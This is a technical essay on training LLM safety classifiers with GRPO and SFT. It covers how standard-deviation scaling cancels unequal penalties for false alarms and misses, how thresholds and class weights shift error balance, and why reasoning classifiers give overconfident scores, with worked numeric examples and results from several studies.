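*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, November 2026) reports that training raised first-attempt accuracy from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. Probes trained to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activations worked about equally well on all 13 checkpoints, so the model had not become better at representing mistakes. Bangera and Gupta take this as evidence that training selects among solutions the model could already produce. The high starting figure of 94.5 percent supports this interpretation, but the rise to 96.9 percent could reflect some new ability.

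*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It argues that models rely mostly on features they already had, so they improve mainly on easy problems. Training can also teach them to solve harder problems, but they forget how to solve some easy ones in the process, so the total doesn't show the gain.

Most of this evidence suggests that training mainly selects among answers the model could already produce, while adding some new ability on hard problems. To test for new ability in a safety classifier, researchers could count an answer as correct only if it also identified the rule the post breaks and the passage that breaks it. Lucky guesses would rarely pass, so best-of-N would be a better measure of what the model can do.

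### Is it only a different threshold?

A one-token classifier may not need GRPO to balance its errors, because SFT already rewards it for giving accurate probabilities. Suppose that 100 posts look alike to the model, and 70 of them have the gold label "unsafe". If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of q on each post, its average SFT loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the true share. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, the average reward is

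0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The best strategy under this reward is to say "unsafe" every time.

GRPO's standard-deviation scaling changes the objective from p, the probability of a correct verdict, to arcsin √p. For the 100 similar posts, this objective is also highest at q = 1. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that fine-tuning on correct samples instead maximises approximately log p.

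Davis and Recht compare the choice between these functions to the choice between log loss and hinge loss, two standard ways to train a classifier, and see no general reason to prefer one. If every input has a clear answer, the functions all have the same optimum. If similar posts have different labels, SFT trains the model toward a probability, while GRPO trains it toward the more common verdict. An operator who has an accurate probability of 0.7 can flag the post or pass it, depending on how harmful each kind of error would be. GRPO in effect sets the threshold at 0.5 during training.

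*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) compared SFT and GRPO on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The GRPO models were 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the SFT models, but the average gap between their confidence and accuracy was 11 to 12 points, compared with 4 to 5 for SFT. Only the GRPO models reasoned before answering, so reasoning could account for either difference.

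A higher F1 after GRPO may therefore reflect only a move along the precision-recall curve. We can check this roughly from GuardAdvisor's error rates if we assume that its scores for harmless and harmful prompts form two bell curves of equal width. The centers of the curves would then be 2.5 standard deviations apart after SFT and 2.7 after the final GRPO run. The two intermediate runs, at 2.4 and 2.2, are slightly worse than SFT alone. Under the same assumption, raising the SFT model's threshold to match the final GRPO model's 4.9 percent false alarms would have produced about 20 percent misses, compared with 14 percent for the GRPO model. So GRPO with the new data may have improved the classifier somewhat, but most of the change in balance looks like a shift in threshold.

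A fixed threshold can also hide an improvement. In Khosravi and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B because the model flagged more of the safe prescriptions. The same calculation gives a distance of 2.6 before GRPO and 2.8 after, so GRPO might have raised accuracy with a higher threshold. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a drop from about 14 missed cases to 5.

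To test whether GRPO produces a better classifier or only shifts the threshold, a team could train one model with SFT and another with GRPO on the same data, then adjust the SFT model's threshold until its false-alarm rate matches the GRPO model's. If the two models then miss about the same number of violations, GRPO offers no benefit beyond what adjusting the threshold provides. The team should repeat the comparison at several false-alarm rates, because one model may miss fewer violations at some rates and more at others.

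This test doesn't require accurate probabilities because, as Na points out, recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Calibration needs a separate measure. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, a guard model that ranks content well, was often wrong with high confidence. For a reasoning classifier, averaging the score over several rationales would also help, since Liu, Lu and colleagues found that the score after a single rationale is usually close to 0 or 1.

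Meta's gain of 5 to 15 points in R@P90 is the best evidence that GRPO does more than move the threshold. R@P90 is each model's recall at the threshold where its precision is 90%, so flagging less often cannot raise it. However, the extra expert labels in the GRPO stage may account for part of the gain.

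## Can the reward be set to favour fewer false alarms or fewer misses?

An operator may care much more about one kind of error than the other. A larger penalty for that error has little effect under GRPO's standard-deviation scaling, which cancels most of the difference, but it works if the developer removes the scaling. Developers can also shift the balance by changing the mix of training data, weighting the inputs or moving the threshold.

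### Why standard GRPO ignores the larger penalty

*SemanticShield* (2025) trains a detector for attacks that manipulate recommender systems, using a reward that penalizes misses more than false alarms. GRPO then normalizes the rewards within each group.

All rollouts in a group judge the same input, so they share one gold label. The wrong verdicts in a group are therefore all false alarms if the input is safe, or all misses if it is unsafe. Because no group contains both errors, GRPO never compares their penalties directly.

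Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, derive what happens next. Suppose a share p of the rollouts reach the right verdict and earn H, and the rest earn L. Then

mean = pH + (1 − p)L

H − mean = (1 − p)(H − L)

L − mean = −p(H − L)

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) × (H − L)

The gap H − L appears in both differences and in the standard deviation, so the division removes it. The advantages depend only on p, exactly as they do with rewards of 1 and 0. For example, suppose a correct verdict earns +1, a false alarm −2 and a miss −1, and that 6 of 8 rollouts are correct:

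| | Safe input | Unsafe input |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if correct | +1 | +1 |
| Reward if wrong | −2 (false alarm) | −1 (miss) |
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Unscaled advantages | +0.75 and −2.25 | +0.50 and −1.50 |
| Standard deviation | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| Scaled advantages | +0.577 and −1.732 | +0.577 and −1.732 |

Without scaling, the safe input pushes on the weights 1.5 times as hard as the unsafe one. With scaling, the two pushes are equal.

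### The threshold that a reward implies

Unequal rewards matter most for content that the model cannot classify with certainty. Suppose a share u of the posts that the model cannot tell apart are unsafe. Under the rewards above, flagging them all earns an average of u − 2(1 − u) = 3u − 2, and passing them all earns (1 − u) − u = 1 − 2u. Flagging earns more only when u is above 0.6, so the reward encourages the model to flag content that is more than 60 percent likely to be unsafe.

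In general,

threshold = gap on safe inputs / (gap on safe inputs + gap on unsafe inputs)

where each gap is the reward for the right verdict minus the reward for the wrong one. Here the gaps are 3 and 2. Doubling the penalty for a false alarm from −1 to −2 therefore moves the threshold only from 50 to 60 percent, because correct verdicts also earn a point. To reach 90 percent, a false alarm would have to cost 17 points. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains the same relationship in terms of costs, with an example in which a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. That puts the threshold at 25 percent.

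Scaled GRPO treats the two gaps as equal, so the threshold stays at 50 percent whatever penalties the developer has chosen.

### When other rewards vary within the group

The size of the penalty cancels out completely only if a group contains just two distinct reward values. Adding a reward term for format or rationale quality usually introduces more values, and then the size of the penalty has some effect.

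Suppose that one of the six correct rollouts in the example loses half a point for bad formatting. The scaled advantages become:

| Rollout | Safe input | Unsafe input |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | +0.64 | +0.67 |
| Correct, bad format | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.72 | −1.70 |

The developer wanted a wrong verdict to count 50 percent more on the safe input, but it counts only about 1 percent more. The larger penalty mainly makes bad formatting matter less, because GRPO divides the formatting loss by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the larger penalty increases.

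Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TAR*, prove a related result for AI agents that are penalised for unnecessary web searches. When every answer in a group is correct, reducing the penalty barely changes its effect on the update, unless the penalty is so small that the constant in GRPO's denominator matters. The size of the penalty does affect the update in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers.

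*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) proposes a way to preserve the size of one reward term. It scales the answer reward as usual, but only subtracts the group mean from the penalty for extra looks at an image, without scaling it. The developer of a safety classifier could treat the verdict reward, which includes the penalties for false alarms and misses, in the same way as that penalty, and scale the format and rationale terms separately.

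### Experiments with larger penalties

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to triage computer-security alerts. The model either closes an alert as harmless or sends it to a human analyst. For a false alert, the reward is +1 for closing it and 0 for sending it on. For a real attack, the reward is −1 for closing it and +0.5 for sending it on. Closing therefore has the higher expected reward when the chance of an attack is below 40 percent. If scaling made the gap between the right and wrong decision the same for false alerts and real attacks, that threshold would rise to 50 percent.

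Canale then multiplied the penalty for closing an attack alert by five, which should have lowered the limit to 15 percent. The test used attack types absent from training. The model wrongly closed 57 and 68 percent of these alerts in two runs with the original penalty, and 43 and 70 percent with the larger one. Canale attributes this mixed result partly to the scaling. The runs also had few updates, because only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups had unequal rewards.

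Dong, Shi and colleagues (*TAP*, 2026) found a similar problem with agents that use software tools. In their tasks, acting without checking first usually works but occasionally causes serious harm. Even when they multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8, the agents rarely checked and caused harm in most of the risky cases. If one rollout in a group of 8 causes harm, dividing by the group's standard deviation limits its advantage to −√7, or about −2.65, however large the penalty.

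Their alternative standardizes the rewards and then gives the worst rollouts exponentially more weight. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model caused harm in 31 percent of risky cases before training, 86 percent after GRPO and none after this method. But the method would not help a safety classifier favor one type of error over the other. If 6 of 8 verdicts were correct, the correct ones would get an advantage of +0.96 and the wrong ones −2.88, whether the input was safe or unsafe, because standardizing removes the difference between the penalties for false alarms and misses.

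### Removing the scaling

Zuo and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether Microsoft's Copilot assistant should show ads at a given point in a conversation. An unwanted ad is a false alarm and a missed opportunity for an ad is a miss, so the problem has the same form as safety classification. As in Dr. GRPO, they subtracted the group mean from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

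Annotators labelled 30,000 conversations, and GPT-5 wrote a rationale for each label. After removing rationales that contradicted their labels or the guidelines, Zuo and colleagues used 24,000 examples for SFT and 3,000 for GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The GRPO stage used the rewards from the worked example, +1, −2 and −1. They report only changes relative to GPT-5 with a prompt, but combining these with the reported changes in balanced accuracy gives the approximate rates in brackets:

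| Model | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a prompt | baseline (12%) | baseline (95%) |
| SFT | −75% (3%) | −17% (79%) |
| SFT, then unscaled GRPO | −39% (7%) | no change (95%) |

The final model showed far fewer unwanted ads than GPT-5 without missing more opportunities. But GRPO more than doubled the SFT model's false-positive rate, even though the reward penalized false positives most. The SFT model had become too cautious and missed about 21 percent of opportunities. Those misses lowered its reward more than its false positives did, unless conversations unsuited to ads were about five times as common as suitable ones.

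GRPO had the opposite effect on a second classifier, which judges whether an ad is relevant to a conversation. The implied false-positive rate fell from 76 percent after SFT to 62 percent after GRPO, and the true-positive rate fell from 91 to 82 percent. In both tasks, GRPO reduced the error that the SFT model made more often, and it might have done so even with equal penalties for both errors.

By the bell-curve estimate applied earlier to GuardAdvisor, the distance between the two classes grew from about 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations for the decision to show ads, which suggests a better classifier. For relevance it stayed at about 0.6, so the change there looks like a shift in threshold. Zuo and colleagues report no run with scaled GRPO or with equal penalties, so we cannot tell from their results how much either choice contributed.

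In their work on prescriptions, Khosravi and colleagues preserve the gap in another way. They subtract the group mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so safe and unsafe inputs share the same divisor. They deduct an extra point for a miss and 0.3 for each wrongly flagged risk. They added both penalties after a first run in which recall fell and the model flagged too many risks. Together with the rest of the reward, the penalties imply a threshold of roughly 40 percent for a prescription with at most one risk.

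Most of Khosravi and colleagues' twelve models ended up with fewer misses but more false alarms. The clearest case is WildGuard-7B, whose recall rose from 87.1 to 98.8 percent while its false-alarm rate rose from 3.7 to 12.8 percent. They did not test the penalty or the scaling separately.

Without the scaling, the size of each update depends on the units of the reward. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, with rewards of 1 and 0, removing the scaling can shrink the advantages in a group of 8 by nearly a factor of three. A developer who removes it should therefore retune the learning rate.

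### Changing the data, the weights or the threshold

A developer can aim for the same 60 percent threshold in several ways:

| Method | Setting | Does it survive GRPO's scaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal rewards | +1 correct, −2 false alarm, −1 miss | no |
| Class sampling | show safe inputs 1.5 times as often | yes |
| Input weights | multiply advantages on safe inputs by 1.5 after scaling | yes |
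| Class-weighted SFT | multiply the loss on safe examples by 1.5 | does not apply |
| Threshold | flag scores above 0.6 | does not apply |

Class sampling, which sets the share of unsafe inputs, is the simplest change to the training data, and many developers make it unintentionally. Suppose half of the training inputs are unsafe but only 1 percent of live traffic is. A post with a 50 percent chance of being unsafe in the training set has only a 1 percent chance in live traffic. A classifier trained on the balanced set to flag posts with more than a 50 percent chance of being unsafe will still flag posts just above that threshold in live traffic, and most of those flags will be false alarms.

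Sampling is also harder to control in GRPO than in SFT, because unanimous groups contribute nothing. In the MobileGrail experiments with the Qwen model, groups for violations were twelve times as likely to have unequal rewards as groups for harmless steps. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces unanimous groups, but this can change the mix of classes in the batch unless the developer fills a quota for each class.

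Weighting inputs changes how much each example counts in training without changing the data. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which extracts information from patients' writing, weights each example according to the rarest category it contains, so that common categories do not dominate training. For a safety classifier, weighting by rarity would usually put more weight on unsafe content and so lead to fewer misses. Weights based on how serious each kind of error is could instead favour fewer false alarms.

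Weights and unequal rewards have little effect on inputs that the model can classify reliably. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that when training includes a KL penalty, the best possible model depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty's strength β. Without scaling, a gap of H − L between the rewards for correct and wrong verdicts multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by exp((H − L)/β). When β is small, gaps of 2 and 3 both push the model to near-certainty, as Mroueh's analysis of scaled GRPO also predicts. The size of the gap matters when safe and unsafe inputs look alike, or when training stops early.

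Class-weighted SFT shifts the probabilities the model gives. If 70 of 100 similar posts are unsafe and safe examples count 1.5 times as much, the loss is lowest when the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5 × 0.3) = 0.61. The usual cut-off of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of 60 percent, but the operator can no longer read the score as the chance of a violation. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that class weights alone cannot always reflect how serious each error is. With several categories, the seriousness of an error may depend on which wrong category the model chose, but a class weight depends only on the right one.

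Moving the threshold requires no training. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) leaves the model frozen and sets the threshold according to how serious each kind of error is. It also considers the false omission rate, the share of passed items that are unsafe. In the example of 10,000 messages, 10 of the 9,712 passed messages are unsafe, a rate of 0.1 percent. One classifier can serve a children's site and a news forum with different thresholds, whereas changing the reward means training a separate model for each.

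Moving the threshold is therefore the natural first choice for a one-token classifier with accurate scores. A reasoning classifier's score after a single rationale is often close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes few verdicts, and there is more reason to use sampling, weights or unscaled rewards.

### Optimising F1

A developer who judges a classifier by its F1 might want to use F1 as the reward. In terms of counts,

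F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + false alarms + misses)

A single rollout gives one verdict on one item, which is too little to calculate a useful F1. On an unsafe item, F1 is 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if it doesn't. On a safe item, a false alarm gives 0, but a correct pass gives 0 divided by 0, so the developer has to choose its value. Counting it as 1 makes the reward ordinary accuracy, while counting it as 0 gives a correct pass the same reward as a false alarm, so false alarms are not penalised.

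An F1 reward is possible when each output contains several labels. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) trains a model to assign a set of diagnosis codes and rewards each output with the F1 of its codes. This per-output F1 stands in for the F1 over the whole test set, which cannot be used to score a single rollout. Khosravi and colleagues use F1 over risk categories and set it to 1 when the model correctly flags none.

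For a verdict of safe or unsafe, Mao and colleagues offer a more exact solution. F1 is a ratio of two averages over the data, and they prove that optimising such a ratio is equivalent to minimising an ordinary average cost. The costs depend on λ, the best score that the classifier can reach. For F1, flagging an unsafe item gains 2 − λ and flagging a safe one loses λ, so flagging pays when

(2 − λ)u > λ(1 − u), which simplifies to u > λ/2

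If the best possible F1 is 0.8, the threshold for flagging an input is a 40 percent probability that it is unsafe, and a miss counts 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. Nobody knows the best possible F1 before training, but a developer can start with a guess, measure F1 on validation data, reset the penalties and train again. The rewards would differ between safe and unsafe inputs, so GRPO would have to run without dividing by each group's reward standard deviation.

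Moving the threshold of an accurate classifier can also optimise F1. Mao and colleagues argue that this may not reach the best F1 when the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. In a two-dimensional example, the straight line that best separates the classes by a standard criterion has a different slope from the line with the best F-score. Moving the threshold shifts the line without rotating it. A large language model is much more flexible, so it may gain less from training directly for F1.

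### Optimising recall at fixed precision

A developer maximising recall at 90% precision (R@P90) can allow at most one false alarm for every nine catches. *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (Peng, Travadi and colleagues, 2025) optimises the model's weights and the threshold together under this kind of constraint.

Ordinary gradient training cannot optimise precision or recall directly. A tiny change in the weights shifts every score slightly but usually moves none across the threshold, so precision and recall stay the same and their gradients are zero. The common workaround is to replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. Peng and colleagues show on a small artificial dataset that if the curve is gentle, the estimated precision never reaches 0.8, so a target of 0.9 looks impossible even though some thresholds achieve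 it. A steeper curve improves the estimate, but the gradient almost disappears.

Their method gives each example a variable s, which should be 1 if its score a is above the threshold t and 0 if it is below. They enforce this with the equation

s + max(s + a − 1 − t, 0) − max(s + a − t, 0) = 0

With a score of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, s = 1 gives 1 + 0.3 − 1.3 = 0, while s = 0 gives −0.3 and breaks the rule. The expression has a usable gradient almost everywhere, and training penalizes violations of the rule. This method outperformed earlier ones on image, text and tabular data.

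It suits a one-token classifier, whose score changes smoothly with its weights. A reasoning classifier samples a rationale first, and gradients do not pass through the sampling. GRPO can learn from a reward that has no gradient, but it needs a reward for each verdict, and precision is measured over a set of verdicts. A developer could instead run unscaled GRPO and raise the penalty for false alarms until precision on a validation set reaches 90 percent. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Zuo and colleagues tested this.

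## Can the classifier's confidence scores still be trusted?

Moving the threshold is the easiest way to trade false alarms for misses, but it works only if the classifier's scores separate doubtful content from clear cases. A reasoning classifier trained with GRPO tends to score almost everything close to 0 or 1, including the content it gets wrong. This is mainly because the rationale already determines the verdict by the time the model gives it. GRPO's standard-deviation scaling can also produce extreme scores in a different setting, where the model writes its confidence as a number.

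### Calibration and expected calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to the label it chose, so a post with an "unsafe" score of 0.1 gets the verdict "safe" with 90 percent confidence.

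The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
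|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is 6.5 points, and the classifier is overconfident in every bin.

A low ECE does not make the scores useful. A classifier that is right 88 percent of the time and always reports 88 percent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't be used to tell which verdicts are wrong. ECE also falls when accuracy rises, even if the confidence scores on the remaining mistakes are just as high.

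### Thresholds and human review

Operators use graded scores to set thresholds and to decide which content people should check. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the value of human review on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. If people judged the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B was least confident, the model's error rate would fall from 17.3 percent on all items to 8.4 percent on the rest. For OLMo-2-7B, the rate would fall only from about 32 to 25 percent, even though OLMo had the lower expected calibration error (12.7 points against 16.8).

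Hu also tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a single number fitted on labelled data. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with OLMo's best value of 2.7, and 0.62 with Llama-3.1-8B's best value of 9.0. Scaling cut the ECE of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But it left the items in the same order, so the same ones would go to reviewers and recall at 90 percent precision (R@P90) would stay the same, which is why calibration and ranking need separate tests.

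### GRPO and SFT on 500 examples

Yaldiz and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services (AWS), trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples from the OpenAI Moderation dataset. They tested the models on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest, which they had kept out of training. The SFT models learned to give only the label, while the GRPO models wrote a rationale first. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, then ECE in points:

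| Test set and model size | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, 1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation, 4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation, 8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| XSTest, 1.7B | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 |
| XSTest, 4B | 80.9 / 18.2 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| XSTest, 8B | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

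For the smallest model, GRPO was 4 points more accurate than SFT on both test sets. For the largest, the 8B model, GRPO led by less than one point on OpenAI Moderation, and SFT classified two or three more of the 450 XSTest prompts correctly. GRPO's expected calibration error was still almost 7 points higher than SFT's on both test sets. An operator who chose GRPO for the 8B model would lose usable confidence scores for almost no gain in accuracy.

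In every GRPO result, accuracy and ECE add up to between 99.5 and 100. A classifier that was completely certain of every verdict would show this pattern, because its calibration error would equal its error rate. The 1.7B model was already overconfident before training, with sums of about 98 on both test sets, and GRPO did not remove that overconfidence.

The accuracy figures for both methods are probably a little too high, because Yaldiz and colleagues used the test set to choose the best checkpoint. SFT's low ECE on OpenAI Moderation may also be a favourable case, since the training and test examples came from the same dataset. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that Qwen3Guard, a classifier that gives its verdict without reasoning, had an average ECE of 13.8 points on benchmarks outside its training data.

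### Is the cause GRPO or the reasoning?

The AWS study did not include an SFT model that reasoned. Chegini and colleagues partly provide this missing control, because they trained a Llama classifier on written rationales with SFT and no reinforcement learning. When the classifier reasoned, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. When it answered directly, its scores were more moderate, often between 0.3 and 0.7.

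Chegini and colleagues also tracked the score during the rationale by stopping the model after each token and asking for the label. In one case, a Llama model without safety training initially gave a safe message a 9 percent chance of being unsafe, which rose to 99 percent by the end of the rationale. On average, the scores of false alarms rose steadily over the rationale. Reasoning can therefore produce extreme scores without GRPO.

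GRPO can make confidence scores more extreme. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. But its expected calibration error (ECE) across five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 24.8 points, because its accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent.

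Reasoning does not always have this effect. Hu tested a Llama model trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its accuracy was 81.5 percent and its ECE was 10.9 points, so its average confidence was at most about 92 percent. The ordinary Llama model, answering directly, had an ECE of 36.8 points.

### The verdict token repeats the rationale's conclusion

A reasoning classifier's rationale usually contains a sentence such as "this post breaks the rule on threats" before the verdict. The classifier can then easily predict the label that follows, even if that sentence is false. The probability of the verdict token therefore measures how clearly the rationale points to a label, not how likely the label is to be right.

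Yaldiz and colleagues tested this by swapping rationales. They took inputs on which the model was nearly certain of its verdict and replaced each rationale with one from another input that had led to the opposite verdict. On OpenAI Moderation, the verdict flipped in 92 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the new verdicts also had a confidence close to 1. If the verdict token had reflected a fresh assessment of the message, its probability should have dropped.

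Before training the models, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs for each training example. On OpenAI Moderation, between 95 and 99.8 percent of these outputs gave the verdict token a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, so it had hardly any with moderate confidence to reinforce. Those outputs would not earn a higher reward anyway, because a correct verdict earns 1 whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.999.

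Penalising wrong verdicts doesn't lower the confidence much either, because the gradient on a token's log-odds is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For a verdict token with p = 0.999, the gradient is a thousandth of the advantage, so nearly all of the correction changes the rationale.

The model's uncertainty shows up in how its rationales vary from sample to sample. If 7 in 10 of its rationales for a post end in "unsafe", its overall probability for that label is about 0.7, but the score after any single rationale is close to 0 or 1. Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute their moderation models' poor recall at 90% precision (R@P90) to this clustering of scores near 0 and 1.

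### Extreme scores from standard-deviation scaling

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports overconfidence with a different cause. The models had to state the probability of an uncertain event, and their reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so it should favour the true probability.

In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers, GRPO pushed every prediction to the nearest extreme. Categories with a rate above 50 percent got the highest available probability, 0.99, and the others got the lowest, 0.01. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 23.9 points, compared with 0.2 when GRPO did not divide by the group's standard deviation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell had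 an ECE of 29.2 points with this scaling and 3.6 without it, while accuracy was about the same (67 and 68 percent). PPO, which does not use this scaling, also gave well-calibrated predictions.

A small example shows how the scaling does this. Suppose reviewers would label 70 percent of posts like this one unsafe, and three rollouts write 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8:

| Probability written | Reward if the label is "unsafe" | Reward if the label is "safe" | Average advantage without scaling | Average advantage with scaling |
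|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

Without scaling by the standard deviation, the true value of 0.7 has the highest advantage. The rewards are further apart when the label is "safe", because the logarithm penalizes a confident mistake severely, and this balances the rarity of "safe" labels. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the extra severity, just as it cancels unequal penalties for false alarms and misses. The more common label then dominates, and 0.8 gets a higher advantage than 0.7. As the predictions rise, the rewards for the rarer label spread out further and the scaling reduces their influence even more, which pushes the predictions higher still.

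Removing the scaling would not make the verdict token's probability a reliable confidence score. The usual reward for a safety classifier depends only on the label, so it has no confidence term for the scaling to distort. The rationale would also still determine the verdict before the model generated it. Yaldiz and colleagues report no run without the scaling, so this conclusion is based on the form of the reward and on their swap test.

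To benefit from Bereket and Leskovec's result, a developer would have to change the task so that the classifier writes a probability of a violation and a proper scoring rule determines its reward. That might suit borderline posts on which reviewers disagree, since the right output for them is something like 0.7.

### Correcting the scores after training

The remedy that takes the least compute is to correct the scores without changing the model. Isotonic regression does this by fitting a non-decreasing step function from raw scores to observed frequencies, so a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. When Yaldiz and colleagues applied it to their GRPO models, ECE on OpenAI Moderation fell from 12.2 to 4.8 points for the 1.7B model, from 11.0 to 4.9 for the 4B model, and from 10.7 to 4.1 for the 8B model.

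Fitting the correction takes a set of labelled examples and almost no computation, but it may not suit other content. On XSTest, the 1.7B model still had an ECE of 12.8 points after a correction fitted on OpenAI Moderation. The correction also cannot recover distinctions that the scores have lost. If a violation and a harmless post both score 0.9999, they will get the same corrected score, and no threshold can separate them.

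Chegini and colleagues tried two simple changes that can alter the ranking. One was to tell reasoning models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90 percent certain. On ToxicChat, this one-sentence addition to the prompt raised recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate from 21.5 to 40.1 percent for QwQ-32B and from 35.9 to 55.0 percent for K2-Think. The models still did better without reasoning.

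They also averaged the score given after a rationale with the score from a direct answer, which takes one extra short call. On a set of Covid-19 questions, where the task was to spot answers that the source text did not support, recall at the same false-positive rate was 26.6 percent without reasoning, 70.6 percent with reasoning, and 79.2 percent with the average. They tested the average only on this kind of task, so its value for safety classification is still uncertain.

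### Averaging over several rationales

Since the uncertainty lies in the choice of rationale, an operator can sample several rationales and average the scores. In symbols,

P(unsafe | x) = average over rationales r of P(unsafe | x, r)

If five rationales give scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.99, the average is 0.79, which ranks the post below one whose five scores are all near 0.99.

On Meta's second task, Liu, Lu and colleagues compared this with a single rationale written at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token. With rationales sampled at temperature 1.0, the gains in R@P90 were:

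| Rationales per post | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in R@P90 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A single sampled rationale gained 0.03 without any averaging, so averaging added at most about 0.02. Results did not improve beyond four rationales, and the dip at eight suggests that differences of about 0.02 may be noise. Temperatures above 1.0 made results worse because the model more often wrote output that the program could not read.

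Averaging over several rationales requires generating several times as much text for each post. The benefit depends on how often the rationales disagree. They rarely did in Na's tests of GuardReasoner, so an average there would stay close to 0 or 1 for most inputs.

### Deciding, reflecting and deciding again

Liu, Lu and colleagues got a much larger gain on Meta's third task by changing the output format, which raised R@P90 from 0.05 to 0.59. The model writes its rationale, gives a first decision, answers narrower questions, such as whether the post contains a web address, and then gives a final decision. The probability of that final decision is the score.

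R@P90 can jump like this when many scores cluster near the top of the scale. A few harmless posts that score 0.999 can keep precision below 90 percent at every threshold except one that catches almost no violations. Ranking those posts lower then allows a threshold that catches many violations to reach 90 percent precision. The result comes from one task and has no confidence interval, so it doesn't show how much other classifiers would gain.

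It is also unclear why the format helps. The answers to the narrower questions may support different decisions, so the final decision no longer repeats a single stated conclusion. Researchers could test this by swapping in answers from another post, as in the AWS experiment. The format adds a short block of text to each output, which takes far less compute than sampling four rationales, but someone has to write suitable questions for each policy.

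### Training the verdict token separately

Yaldiz and colleagues changed the training itself. They applied GRPO only to the rationale, and trained the verdict token with a cross-entropy loss of the kind used in SFT:

loss = GRPO loss on the rationale + λ × cross-entropy on the verdict token

The target for the verdict token is a probability of 1 when the verdict is right, and an equal probability for every label (0.5 each for "safe" and "unsafe") when it is wrong. The gold label is not the target for wrong verdicts because that could teach the model to give a verdict that contradicts its own rationale. λ is set to 0.001.

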